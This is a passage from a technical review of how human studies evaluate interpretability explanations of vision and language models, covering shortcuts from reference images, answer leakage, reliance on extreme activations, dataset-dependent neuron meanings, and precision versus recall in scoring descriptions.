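Removing all the reference images can also fail to reveal a shortcut that the references create. In the usual test with two different query images, many studies show participants two sets of references, one that activates the unit strongly and one that activates it weakly. If the weakly activating references show corn and so does one of the query images, participants can pick the other query image without knowing what the unit responds to.

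Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, tested whether people do this. They kept the weakly activating references but replaced the strongly activating ones with photographs from the middle of each unit's ranking (number 25,000 out of 50,000), which contain almost no information about the unit. Participants should then have scored 50%. The 62 people shown units from the network ResNet-50 scored 60.0%, and the 46 shown units from another network, ViT-B/32, scored 53.6%. Both results are too far above 50% to be luck.

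*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* reported 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32, which made ResNet-50 look slightly easier to understand. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues subtract the new control scores, which leaves 23 points for ResNet-50 and about 26 for ViT-B/32, and conclude that the ranking reverses. But the reversal depends on using subtraction. Dividing each gain by the largest possible gain over the control score gives 57.5% for ResNet-50 and 56.9% for ViT-B/32, which is a tie. The control experiment is good evidence that the original three-point lead meant nothing, but it isn't good evidence that ViT-B/32 is easier to understand.

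A participant who rules out corn has learned one thing the unit doesn't respond to, which is some understanding of the unit, since the weakly activating photographs are part of the explanation. But this is much less than knowing what the unit does respond to, and the score doesn't distinguish the two.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues designed a task in which participants study the photographs that most activate a unit, with heatmaps and a synthetic image, then click where they think the unit responds in a new photograph. This leaves no wrong image to rule out. A click on a spot with average activation scores 50, and a click on the strongest spot scores 100. Median scores for six networks ranged from 71 to 86. The researchers believe people need real understanding to do well on this task, but people who always click on the main object would probably score above 50 too, just as the main-object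 rule beat chance with the covered photographs. Testing a group that hasn't seen any explanation would show how much of a score of 86 comes from clicking on the main object.

### Three scenarios with different amounts of prior knowledge

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested six kinds of heatmap on 1,150 crowdworkers in three scenarios, and handled prior knowledge differently in each. Participants saw five photographs with the labels a model had given them, then predicted its labels for seven new ones, and repeated this process for a total of three rounds. Most also saw a heatmap with each labelled photograph, but one group saw none. Another group saw a dummy heatmap, which marked whatever tends to catch the eye and had nothing to do with the model. The researchers included it in case seeing any heatmap makes people pay more attention.

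The first model was a real version of the snow classifier, which distinguished huskies from wolves by the background. It mislabelled half of the photographs in the study, so people who named the actual animal would score 50%. The second model sorted leaves into two plant families that differ in their veins and edges rather than their shape. The researchers did not control for prior knowledge here because they didn't expect crowdworkers to know botany. The third model distinguished kit foxes from red foxes. Since many people can recognise a fox, the researchers chose a pair of animals that the model often confused, and again used a set of photographs in which it had mislabelled half.

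| Scenario | No heatmap | Dummy heatmap | Best of the six real heatmaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 62% | 59% | 82% |
| Leaves | 75% | 77% | 85% |
| Kit foxes and red foxes | 60% | 56% | 60% |

The table gives average accuracy over the three rounds. People without heatmaps did best on leaves, the subject they knew least about. They were right 70% of the time after seeing only five labelled leaves, presumably because they had spotted some visible difference between the two groups. An unfamiliar subject therefore doesn't guarantee a low score without explanations, because people also learn from the labelled examples. Hase and Bansal found the same with film reviews and income records. Their students predicted 63% and 71% of the model's outputs correctly before seeing any explanation, although giving the true answer every time would have scored only 50%.

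The control group therefore needs to see the same examples and outputs as the other groups, but without the explanations. Colin, Fel and colleagues also put different people in each group so that nobody could improve just by repeating the test, which may have happened with Hase and Bansal's students.

Colin, Fel and colleagues measure a heatmap's usefulness by dividing people's accuracy with the heatmap by their accuracy without it. The best heatmap scores 1.34 for huskies and wolves and 1.13 for leaves. This ratio is unfair to explanations when people already do well without them. Even if a heatmap had helped people get every leaf right, it would have scored only 1.33, less than the best heatmap for huskies and wolves. The results are closer if we calculate the share of errors that the heatmaps removed, which is 54% for huskies and wolves and 40% for leaves.

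No heatmap helped with the foxes. Colin, Fel and colleagues suspect this is because a heatmap shows where to look but not what to look for, a limitation Jin and colleagues also described. Highlighting the background is enough to tell snow from grass, but highlighting the ears of both kinds of fox doesn't show whether the model uses their width or their tips.

### Why units that match everyday categories score higher

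Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues found that people did better on their clicking task with networks that group things into roughly the categories people use. They compared similarity in each network's representations with people's similarity judgements, for example on whether a buffalo is more like a spider or more like grass. Agreement on such broad comparisons had a rank correlation with the clicking score of 0.84 on one dataset and 0.71 on another, though the second was not statistically significant. Agreement on fine distinctions, such as how alike two species of butterfly are, showed no clear link to the score. These findings are tentative because they come from only six networks.

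People may understand familiar units better because they already have the concept. A few photographs are enough to call it to mind, and they can apply it to new images. But familiarity can also inflate the score. Suppose the dog channel responds only to wet black noses. A participant who sees its photographs and thinks "dogs" is wrong, but can still use what they know about dogs to pick the poodle over the lamp post every time. Diagonal stripes beside a bright edge have no everyday name, so participants judging a unit that responds to them have to compare the images piece by piece, without an approximately right idea to help them.

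A harder test would separate the two possibilities. For the dog channel, participants could choose between a photograph of a dog with its nose covered and the same photograph with its ears covered. If participants still scored higher on familiar units in trials like this, and people without explanations did no better on familiar units than on others, the difference would come from the explanations rather than from prior knowledge.

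Someone choosing which network to use can reasonably count familiarity in a unit's favor, on the view that fitting human concepts is what makes a unit interpretable. But the score then measures how well the network fits people's concepts, and a high score doesn't show that the explanations are good. Prior knowledge is less of a problem when researchers compare two kinds of explanation for the same units with the same query images, because it helps both groups equally. It is more of a problem when they compare networks, or claim that people understand a unit because they scored 80%.

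### Taking prior knowledge away

Researchers can keep prior knowledge from affecting answers by testing people on material they know nothing about, such as Baer and colleagues' artificial curves. But people who use explanations in their work do have prior knowledge, and the explanations may only be useful in combination with it.

*Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) makes this argument formally. It distinguishes emulation tasks, in which a model copies judgements that people already make well, such as naming objects, from discovery tasks, in which people don't know the right answer, such as predicting who will reoffend. Prior knowledge is a particular problem for forward simulation in emulation tasks.

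They then prove that if people know nothing about the subject of a discovery task, an explanation computed only from the model can help them predict the model but can't help them judge whether it is right. In their example, an alien who knows no human language sees that a model has highlighted "basketball" in an article it labelled as sport. The alien can learn that the model connects this string of letters with sport but, unlike a person, can't tell whether the connection makes sense. The theorem is close to Guo and colleagues' result that an ideal decision-maker gains nothing from such explanations.

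Chen, Feng and colleagues also asked 242 people to judge from someone's age and education whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. A simulated AI gave its own answer and highlighted either age or education as the reason. For 106 of the participants, the researchers replaced the words "age" and "education" with "feature A" and "feature B". These participants agreed with the AI 71% of the time, compared with 54% for those who saw the real names.

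The researchers call the higher agreement over-reliance, but they also write that people with no intuitions about a task do best to follow the AI. The AI's predictions contradicted common sense on four of the eight profiles. For example, it predicted a low income for a young person with a master's degree and gave age as the reason. People who ignored the AI and used common sense would have agreed with it 50% of the time. Those who saw the real names agreed with it 54% of the time, so they seem to have relied mostly on what they already believed.

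The explanation made less difference than whether the AI's answer matched common sense. Among the 70 people who thought that education matters more than age and that income rises with both, agreement was 91% when the AI gave the common-sense answer and highlighted education, and 84% when it gave the same answer but highlighted age. When the AI's answer went against common sense, agreement was 22% to 25%.

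A study with meaningless material can show whether people learn anything about a model from an explanation, but it is a poor guide to what doctors or loan officers will do with the same explanation. One compromise is to keep familiar material and choose cases so that the model is wrong half the time, as Colin, Fel and colleagues did. Participants still have their prior knowledge but can't score well by using it alone. However, the researcher needs a model that makes enough mistakes, and participants see a model that looks much worse than it is.

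### Explanations that give the answer away

An explanation leaks if people can work out the model's output from the explanation alone. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) includes a question about what marathon runners who push themselves too hard might be prone to, with the options passing out, death and exhaustion. The model's explanation was "if you are running too hard, you are likely to be exhausted". Anyone who reads this can predict that the model chose exhaustion, even if they learn nothing about why.

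Explanations that aren't sentences can also leak the model's answer. LIME, one of the methods that Hase and Bansal tested, nearly gives away the output by displaying the model's predicted probability along with the important features. A heatmap that covers only the dog in a photograph of a dog and a cat gives away the label. This leakage does no harm in a decision task, because the model's answer is already on the screen, but it can produce a perfect score in forward simulation. Hase and Bansal list three earlier studies that tested people on the same items that the explanations covered.

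Hase, Zhang and colleagues don't consider leakage a fault in an explanation, because people's explanations for their own answers usually contain the answer. They estimated that about 85% of human-written explanations leaked the answer in a collection for common-sense questions, and about 97% in a collection for judgements about whether one sentence follows from another. To measure what an explanation contributes besides the answer, they proposed a score called leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS).

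For each item, an observer tries to predict the model's output three times: from the input alone, from the explanation alone, and from both. A correct prediction counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The item's gain is the result with both minus the result with the input alone, which removes answers that the observer could have guessed anyway. An explanation counts as leaking if the observer is right from the explanation alone. The score is the average of the two groups' mean gains, however many items each group contains:

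LAS = ½ × (mean gain on leaking items + mean gain on non-leaking items)

Suppose 80 of 100 explanations leak, and they raise accuracy on their items by 35 percentage points. The other 20 don't leak, and they lower accuracy by 5 points. The raw gain is 0.8 × 35 − 0.2 × 5 = 27 points. The adjusted gain, which weights the two groups equally, is (35 − 5)/2 = 15 points.

The adjustment can change which explanations look best. On the common-sense questions, an observer who saw both the input and the explanation predicted 92% of one model's answers and 90% of the answers explained by people. After adjustment, the people's explanations showed a gain of almost 15 points, while the model's showed a loss of about 1 point, which is indistinguishable from zero.

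Leakage still affects an adjusted score, because the leaking items supply half of it. In the example with 100 items, the adjusted gain is 15 points even though the explanations that didn't give away the answer made predictions worse. Researchers should therefore also report the leaking and non-leaking groups separately.

The score also becomes unstable when nearly all explanations leak. If 97 of 100 explanations leak, the other three determine half the score, and each counts about 32 times as much as a leaking one. *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022) repeats a related objection from earlier work, that very frequent leakage may defeat the purpose of averaging the two groups.

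The observer in most of these tests was a language model. To check it, three of the researchers made the predictions themselves for 600 items. They could work out the answer from 87 of the 214 explanations that the language model had classed as non-leaking. People evidently notice leaks that a language model misses, so a study of human understanding should use people to measure leakage. This takes more responses, because a person can see an item for the first time only once. The researchers needed 1,800 responses for their 600 items.

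Leakage also inflates ratings. Hase, Zhang and colleagues had crowdworkers rate explanations on a five-point scale. Whether an explanation leaked the answer predicted its rating better than whether it helped the observer. All else being equal, explanations that leaked the answer were rated 0.2 to 0.3 points higher.

### Testing people after the explanation is gone

Researchers can prevent leakage more simply by testing people on new items without explanations. Hase and Bansal did this in their forward-simulation test, as did Colin, Fel and colleagues in their study of heatmaps.

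This makes the test harder in ways that have little to do with understanding. Some of Hase and Bansal's students said they had trouble remembering what they learned from the 16 explained examples. Colin, Fel and colleagues let participants look back at the training examples during the test, which removes most of the strain on memory. But a good explanation of one output may still contain no information about the next input. Hase and Bansal's prototype explanations, which show a similar known case, helped students in counterfactual simulation but not in forward simulation. Hase and Bansal suggest that such explanations may be useful only when shown with the input they explain.

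Counterfactual simulation avoids the problem of leaked answers by keeping the explanation visible and asking participants to predict the model's output on an edited version of the input. Participants already know the original output, so they learn nothing new from an explanation that leaks it. Knowing the original output could still help them if most edits left it unchanged, since they could repeat it. Hase and Bansal therefore chose the edits so that the output changed half the time.

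## Tests that use only the most extreme activations

Even when an explanation leaks nothing, researchers can raise scores by choosing easy test items. In the two-image test, difficulty depends largely on where the query images rank by how strongly they activate the unit. The best-known studies took these images from the top and bottom of the ranking, so their scores measure how well people predict the unit's activations on a tiny, unusual share of its inputs.

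### Why the ends of the ranking are easy

Suppose a researcher tests the dog channel with references and query images from both ends of its ranking. A channel's activation can be negative, so the lowest-ranked photographs are those that make it most negative. These may share their own theme, such as buildings.

Photographs from opposite ends of a channel's activation range usually differ in many ways, so a participant who thinks the channel detects dogs can score 100% even if it actually responds to fur.

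Suppose instead that the query images are a shaggy rug with an activation of 3 and a bowl of fruit with an activation of 1. A participant who thinks "dogs" has to guess, while one who thinks "fur" picks the rug. Items nearer the middle of the activation range can separate a correct idea from one that only works at the extremes.

### An experiment designed for the best possible score

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues introduced this test in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. They tested whether synthetic feature visualizations help people predict the activations of channels in InceptionV1, and included strongly activating photographs as a simple baseline. They designed the experiments to get the best possible performance, as an estimate of the most that such images could help. Participants had unlimited time and learned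 the right answer after every trial. The strongly activating query image always came from the top 110 of 50,000 photographs, and the weakly activating one from the bottom 20.

Ten people who knew about neural networks took part in the first experiment, which covered 45 channels. They were right 82% of the time with synthetic references and 92% with photographs. When they answered correctly, they were also more confident with photographs and about 3.7 seconds faster.

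The second experiment had 23 participants, 13 of them lay people, and 80 channels. Experts did no better than lay people. With a single strongly activating reference, accuracy was 73% for photographs and about 65% for synthetic images. With nine references from each end, as in the first experiment, it was 91% for photographs and 72% for synthetic images. Photographs again led to higher accuracy, but accuracy for synthetic images was ten points lower than in the first experiment. It is hard to say why, because the participants and most of the channels were different.

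Participants used a slider from −100 to +100 to rate how intuitively the synthetic images explained the photographs for three channels. The researchers had taken these channels from a published set of particularly clear ones. The ratings varied widely and averaged near zero. After the second experiment, they had risen significantly for only one channel. A few people called the synthetic images exhausting, and four said their first gut feeling was more reliable.

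Participants' comments also suggest how they scored so high. A few said the choice was trivial once they had recognised the weakly activating query image, which is the process of elimination that Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues later measured. The channels that everybody got right included ones that contrasted dogs with humans, or food with cats. For some other channels, Borowski and colleagues were "often surprised that participants identified the correct image" and couldn't explain it. If the people who built the test can't tell how participants identified the correct image, a correct answer is weak evidence that the participant knew what the channel responds to.

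An upper limit is useful for screening out hopeless methods, but a score of 92% under ideal conditions doesn't show how well people would do under other conditions. Borowski and colleagues warn that their results may not hold for query images with less extreme activations. Quoting the 92% as a measure of how well people understand the network therefore inflates the result.

The choice of extremes may also affect the comparison between photographs and synthetic images. Borowski and colleagues anticipate the complaint that photographs have an unfair advantage when the query images are photographs too, and reasonably reply that explanations should help with natural inputs. However, the reference photographs also ranked close to the strong query image, while the synthetic images activated the channels about ten times as strongly as any of the photographs. The researchers tried stopping the synthesis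 early to match the activations, but the resulting images showed hardly anything meaningful.

### Hand-picked and randomly chosen units

Papers on feature visualization tend to show units that look clear, so readers may wonder whether the rest of the network is as easy to understand. The first experiment used 45 channels. Nine were hand-picked, mostly from an overview by Chris Olah and colleagues, who developed the visualization method, and the other 36 were chosen at random.

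People did slightly better on the hand-picked channels. The difference was not significant for photographs (*p* = .59) or synthetic images (*p* = .18) separately, but it was significant when the two were pooled (*p* = .035). Borowski and colleagues conclude that any effect of hand-picking is small.

With ten participants and nine hand-picked channels, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Accuracy with photographs was also above 90% overall, which left the hand-picked channels little room to do better. The result offers some reassurance about scores on extreme items, but the experiment didn't test whether randomly chosen channels are as clear as hand-picked ones across the rest of their activations.

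### Moving down the ranking

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel tested how much the choice of items matters in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. Their main experiment used the easiest possible items for 767 units from nine vision models. With photographs as references, people were right about 80% of the time for every model. The newest models were no easier to understand than GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), which was almost a decade old.

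They then repeated the test with harder items for two of the models, ResNet-50 and CLIP ResNet-50, a version trained on 400 million images. The reference images still came from the very top and bottom of the ranking, but the strong query image came from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of the unit's activations, and the weak one came from correspondingly far above the bottom.

| Difficulty | Position of the strong query image | Photographs that activate the unit more strongly | Gap between the query images |
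|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | just below the references | about 190 | 7.2 |
| Medium | 99th percentile | about 12,800 | 4.7 |
| Hard | 95th percentile | about 64,000 | 3.3 |
| Very hard | 85th percentile | about 192,000 | 2.1 |

The last two columns are rough calculations that assume a ranking of 1.28 million photographs (the size of the ImageNet training set) and activations that follow a bell curve. The gap is in standard deviations.

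With photographs, accuracy dropped sharply at the medium level and further on the harder items. With synthetic references, accuracy fell close to chance after only a small move away from the extremes. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel report the accuracies in a bar chart without exact figures, but they call the first drop "drastic" and conclude that people's understanding of a unit's overall behaviour is quite limited.

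They describe the medium items as only slightly harder, which is debatable. The strong query image drops from about 190th place to about 12,800th, and if activations follow a bell curve, the gap between the two query images shrinks by a third. But the strong image still activates the unit more strongly than 99% of all photographs do, and it appears beside one from the opposite end of the range, so someone who knows what the unit responds to should usually be able to tell them apart.

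Units that were clear on the easy items did not reliably stay clear on the harder ones. Almost every unit's score fell, but the size of the drop had little to do with its easy score. Some of this is probably noise. Each unit's score comes from about 30 answers, so a unit with a true accuracy of 80% will typically score about seven points too high or too low. Some of the units with the best easy scores were also lucky, and would have dropped even if the items had not become harder. The team released more than 120,000 answers and the query images as *ImageNet Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), so other researchers could estimate how much of the change in ranking is noise.

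The drop in average accuracy is much better supported, since it is based on about 2,500 answers for each model and level. By mistake, only 63 of the 80 units in this comparison were the same at every level, but accuracy also fell quickly for those 63 alone.

### Whether the harder items are fair

One objection is that the harder items test something absent from the reference images. Suppose the dog channel has an activation of 9 for dogs and 4 for striped cushions. The reference images are the top photographs, which show only dogs, so a participant who has learned everything they can from them will still fail when the query image is a cushion.

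Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel considered whether a unit's strongest activations might come from a separate kind of behaviour. They reasoned that if so, a graph of all the unit's activations should have a small extra peak at the high end. The graphs they drew had a single hump that tapered off smoothly. They therefore expect the photographs in the harder items to activate a unit for much the same reasons as the photographs that activate it most strongly.

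This check is weaker than it sounds because the graphs cover 15 random units from GoogLeNet, whereas the harder items tested the two ResNets. A unit can also have a smooth graph while responding to two different things. If dogs produce activations from 5 to 9 and cushions from 2 to 6, the ranges overlap and the graph may show no separate peak. Researchers know of many "polysemantic" units, which respond strongly to several unrelated things. Borowski and colleagues also mention the criticism that maximally activating images may miss features that activate a unit to only, say, 70% of its maximum.

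Even if the objection is correct, the high scores are still misleading. If the reference images leave out the cushions, they explain only part of the unit, and a score of 80% on dogs overstates what people know about it. The fault would then lie with the incomplete explanation, since the participants understood what they saw.

Participants may also get harder items wrong even when they know exactly what a channel detects, because they can misjudge which of two photographs contains more of it. A channel's activation is an average over the whole photograph, so a moderate value could come from a small dog in one corner or from a faint response to texture everywhere. This is a real concern at the 85th percentile, but it less convincingly explains the drop at the 99th, where the two query images should still have very different activations.

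A researcher could separate these explanations by giving another group reference images from the same part of the ranking as the query images. If that group did well, moderate activations would have a recognisable pattern that people don't pick up from the top photographs. If it also did badly, people either can't see the pattern or can't judge how much of it a photograph contains.

### Sparse-autoencoder features beyond the top

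A sparse-autoencoder feature has an activation of exactly zero on most inputs, so the inputs at the bottom of its ranking are all tied. The easy version of the test pairs an input that activates the feature strongly with one that doesn't activate it at all.

*SAEExplainer* (2026), which introduces a system that writes descriptions of such features, still uses pairs of this kind. Three people read a description and chose which of two texts activated the feature. They averaged 43.67 correct answers out of 50 (87%) with the system's descriptions and 31.67 with those of a rival method, Activation Oracles. The two texts were similar in meaning, which should make it harder to choose by general topic alone. But the activating text was always a strong example, so these scores do not measure whether the descriptions fit weaker activations.

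In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) ran a small survey on two features of a vision model, one for branches and one for water. Participants tried to work out what each feature responds to, then predicted how strongly it would respond to different parts of new images, on a scale from 0 to 2. Most named the right concept. The predictions had an average correlation with the true activations of 0.51 for branches and 0.63 for water.

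Six of the 20 test images did not activate the feature anywhere, and only 7 of the 16 participants recognised this for all or nearly all of them. Chiaburu and colleagues found that those seven had written more detailed descriptions of the concepts. With two features and 16 participants, this is only weak evidence that a rough label is enough for strong examples but not for other images. A test that always includes a strong example can't show this, because participants never have to decide that a feature is absent from every image.

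Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, come closest to covering the whole range. They studied features of SmolLM2, a small language model, and divided each feature's activations into ten equal groups (deciles), from weakest to strongest. In each trial, a person saw five short texts and tried to find the intruder, the one text that did not activate the feature. The other four activated it and came from the same decile. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. Highlighting showed which words activated the feature, and the intruder had random words highlighted so that it would not stand out.

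People found the intruder 65% of the time on average across 56 features, and 78% of the time in the highest activation deciles. Corrected for guessing with (accuracy − 0.2)/0.8, these figures are 56% and 73%, so a test that used only the strongest activations would have overstated the average by about 17 points. A third of the features scored above 80% overall, and one in seven scored below 30%.

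This decline is much less steep than the one Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel found, and the studies' different designs may explain part of the gap. Paulo and Belrose's participants compared weak examples with other weak examples, so they didn't have to work out a feature's weak activations from its strongest ones. The results suggest that weak activations often have a visible pattern, but they don't show whether someone who has seen only the strongest examples would recognise it.

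The participants were also the researchers, who know far more about these features than most people. They saw 10 to 20 trials for each feature, so they may have learned from earlier trials, although they mixed trials from different features together to limit this. The intruders were random texts on any topic, which makes them easier to spot than the near misses in *SAEExplainer*.

In a further test, all five texts activated the feature, but the intruder came from a different decile of activation strength than the other four. If a feature meant the same thing at every strength, nobody should be able to find the intruder more often than by guessing, which succeeds 20% of the time. Paulo and Belrose gave this task to a language model, Llama 3.1 70B. It was right 51% of the time when four texts came from the highest decile and the intruder from the lowest, but only about 13% of the time when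 they reversed the deciles.

This may be because strong examples resemble one another, while weak ones vary. A weak example then stands out among strong ones, but a strong example placed among weak ones may look the most typical. If so, top-activating examples make a feature look more uniform than it is. People might respond differently from Llama, and nobody has yet reported the same test with human participants.

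### Accuracy across the whole range

Researchers can plot accuracy against activation level instead of reporting one number. In this invented example, two units have the same score on easy items:

| Position of the strong query image | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Very top | 95% | 95% |
| 99th percentile | 93% | 66% |
| 95th percentile | 88% | 55% |
| 85th percentile | 76% | 51% |

People can predict unit A over much of its range, but for unit B they have learned to recognise only the images that activate it most strongly. We would expect a gradual decline in accuracy, like unit A's, as the two query images become more alike. Unit B's sudden decline is a reason to look for a second kind of behaviour just below its strongest activations.

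A curve can also change a comparison between models. When scores are high everywhere, real differences are hard to detect. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel found that bigger and newer models are no easier to understand, but they tested harder items on only two of the nine models, so the finding rests mostly on the easiest items. The other seven models could have similar scores on those items but very different curves.

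Researchers usually start studying a unit by looking at its top-activating examples, and Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel make this point in support of their own test, which uses extreme items. But researchers then apply the resulting interpretation whenever the unit is active, including at activation levels they never looked at.

A better defence is that strong activations may matter more to the model's output than weak ones. If so, researchers should select test items by their effect on the output, since the strongest activations overall may not be the ones that matter for a given prediction. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues did something like this in their clicking task. They took one random photograph from each of 559 broad categories and tested the three sparse-autoencoder features that contributed most to the model's prediction for it. The photograph did not have to be among those that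 activated a feature most strongly. However, every feature they tested mattered in that photograph, so participants never had to recognise that a feature was missing.

Cost is the main obstacle to measuring full curves. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel estimated that testing every unit in GoogLeNet at a single level of difficulty would take over 200,000 answers and about $25,000. Four levels would cost about four times as much. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues found in a pilot that, on a fixed budget, testing more units gives a more stable score for a model than testing each unit more often. A study could therefore spread its difficulty levels over many units and still get a good curve for the model as a whole. Anyone who wants to rely on a particular unit, such as a supposed dog detector, would have to pay for enough items to measure that unit's curve.

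## Concepts named from top-activating examples

Researchers usually describe a unit, for example as a dog detector, by looking at its top-activating examples and writing down what these have in common. Many then check the description by showing crowdworkers top-activating examples and asking whether it fits. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, call this perhaps the most common way to evaluate descriptions of neurons. Descriptions pass this test easily because they were written to fit examples like these. A description that passes may still depend on which dataset supplied the examples, or fit thousands of inputs that don't activate the unit.

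### One neuron with three meanings

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce et al., 2021) found neurons whose apparent meaning changed with the dataset. BERT is a language model that turns each sentence into 768 numbers in its final layer, and the researchers treated each number as the activation of one neuron. They started with 164,246 questions from Quora. The questions that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs, such as "Angel" by Eric Clapton and "Mad World" by Tears for Fears, so the neuron seemed to detect song titles.

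They then ran the same model on other texts. Among 58,645 sentences from Wikipedia, those that most activated neuron 221 began with a date, such as 15 September 1940. Among 198,085 sentences from novels, they described someone taking an object out of a briefcase, pocket or coat. Each set of top sentences has a clear theme, but a name based on one dataset would have been wrong for the other two.

To find out how common this was, the researchers made sets of ten sentences from these three datasets and a fourth, a random sample of Wikipedia. Each set contained the top sentences for a randomly chosen neuron, the top sentences for a random direction (a mixture of all 768 neurons with random weights), or ten sentences picked at random. Two annotators judged whether each set had a pattern, meaning any property the sentences shared, such as a topic, a phrase or their length. The annotators knew which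 dataset the sentences came from, but not whether they were top-activating or random.

| Ten sentences | Sets | Both saw a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Top for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| Picked at random | 29 | 14% | 38% | 48% |

The 14% understates how readily people see patterns in random sentences, because it counts only the sets in which both annotators saw one. If each judgement counts separately, annotators saw a pattern in about a third of the random sets. Annotators also varied, with one recording 1.6 patterns per set on average and another only 0.56. Even so, sentences in the top-activating sets had much more in common than those in the random sets.

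Each neuron showed 2.5 distinct patterns on average across the four datasets. This average probably comes from only a few neurons, because the 25 neuron sets are spread over all four datasets and only five came from Quora. It suggests that the problem extends beyond neuron 221, but it is not a precise estimate of how large the problem is.

### Why random directions looked meaningful

In BERT, the top-activating sentences for individual neurons shared a clear theme no more often than those for random mixtures of neurons. A theme among the top sentences is therefore not good evidence that BERT has learned to detect a concept with that neuron.

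Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the result to how BERT arranges sentences in its embedding space. Similar sentences lie close together, so the ten sentences farthest along any direction often come from the same region. They therefore resemble one another even if the direction itself means nothing. Another dataset occupies a different part of the space, so its farthest sentences share a different theme. In support of this, the researchers showed that a simple classifier could tell with high accuracy which dataset a sentence came from, using only its BERT embedding.

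They also measured the distances between the top sentences and compared them with each sentence's distances to its nearest neighbours in the whole dataset. The two sets of distances overlapped about two and a half times as much when annotators had seen a pattern as when they hadn't. This supports the explanation, but it doesn't establish their stronger conclusion that the patterns come primarily from such neighbourhoods. The difference was not statistically significant for either of the two Wikipedia datasets.

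A few unusual sentences also appeared among the top examples for many neurons. One Quora question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 of the 768 neurons, and the most unusual 1% of questions filled 48% of top-ten places. Annotators may therefore have seen the same questions under several neurons. But outliers can't fully explain the illusion, because it persisted when the researchers removed the most unusual 10%.

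BERT's neurons do carry some consistent information. For example, the word "quick" becomes steadily rarer in the Quora questions as the activation of neuron 275 rises. Within a single dataset, between 23% and 30% of neuron-word pairs showed a steady rise or fall like this, compared with under 2% by chance. Fewer than 2% of pairs did so in all four datasets, which is still far more than chance would produce. Bolukbasi and colleagues think such relationships are hard to spot in the top sentences because a sentence usually involves several concepts, and the one it shares with its neighbours may not be the one related to the neuron's activation. They recommend testing an interpretation on several datasets.

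The experiment covered one model and mainly its final layer. Researchers now often study sparse-autoencoder features instead, partly because they hope that each feature has a single meaning. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) report that descriptions of these features also depend on which examples researchers use. They had one language model describe about 250 features and another score the descriptions, then repeated this with new random draws of activating examples from the same text collection. On three of their four scores, the ten highest-scoring features in one draw overlapped with the ten highest-scoring in another about as much as expected by chance, or less.

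The average scores changed much less than the scores of individual features, so readers of a paper that reports only averages could miss the problem. The text collections were small, with 10,000 snippets of 32 tokens (words or pieces of words) each, and larger ones might give steadier rankings. The study also can't show whether human raters would be equally inconsistent.

### Recall, precision and correlation

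Using several datasets doesn't solve the other problem, that raters see only inputs that activate the unit. Oikarinen and colleagues describe this problem with two standard measures. A unit counts as active on an input if its activation exceeds a threshold.

recall = (active inputs that the description fits) / (all active inputs)

precision = (active inputs that the description fits) / (all inputs that the description fits)

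Raters who see only top-activating examples can measure a description's recall but not its precision, because they never see inputs that fit the description but leave the unit inactive.

Suppose 5,000 of 50,000 images show dogs, and a unit is active on 500 images, all of dogs in snow. The description "dog" fits every top-activating example, so its recall is 500/500, or 100%. Its precision is only 500/5,000, or 10%, because the unit is inactive on the other 4,500 dog images. Raters would approve both "dog" and "animal".

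Correlation takes both kinds of error into account. For *n* images, let *a* be the unit's activation on an image, and let *c* be 1 if the description fits the image and 0 if it doesn't. With *μ* for an average and *σ* for a standard deviation:

correlation = (1/*n*) × sum over all images of (*a* − *μ*ₐ)(*c* − *μ*꜀) / (*σ*ₐ*σ*꜀)

If the unit's activation is either 1 or 0, it has a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.0995, while "dog" has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.3. Their correlation is (0.01 − 0.01 × 0.1)/(0.0995 × 0.3), or about 0.30. The table compares "dog" with three other descriptions, assuming that 15,000 of the images show animals and 200 show huskies in snow.

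| Description | Images it fits | Recall | Precision | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | 15,000 | 100% | 3% | 0.15 |
| Dog | 5,000 | 100% | 10% | 0.30 |
| Dog in snow | 500 | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Husky in snow | 200 | 40% | 100% | 0.63 |

Recall can't distinguish the first three descriptions, and precision can't distinguish the last two. Only correlation puts "dog in snow" clearly first.

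The two-image test would barely penalise the label "dog" either. If the second query image is a random one that doesn't activate the unit, a participant who believes the unit detects dogs has to guess only when that image also shows a dog, which happens about 9% of the time. Their expected score is about 95%.

Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 measures of how well a description fits a unit. They took descriptions that suited their units and corrupted the labels marking which inputs each description fits. In one test, they randomly removed half of these labels, as if the description were too specific. In the other, they doubled the number of labels by adding more at random, as if the description were too general. A reliable measure should give a lower score in both tests. Recall didn't fall for any unit when they added labels, and precision fell for only 46% of units when they removed them.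 Only five measures passed both tests: correlation, cosine similarity, intersection over union, and two ways of combining precision with recall.

Correlation itself failed when the researchers calculated it from 25 top-activating inputs and 25 random ones, a kind of sampling that several well-known studies of language models have used. Adding false labels then lowered the score for only about 60% of units. The sample looks balanced, but the score still mostly measures recall, because 25 random inputs are unlikely to include one that fits the description of a rare concept without activating the unit. If one image in 200 shows a dog, for example, 25 random images will contain no dog about 88% of the time.

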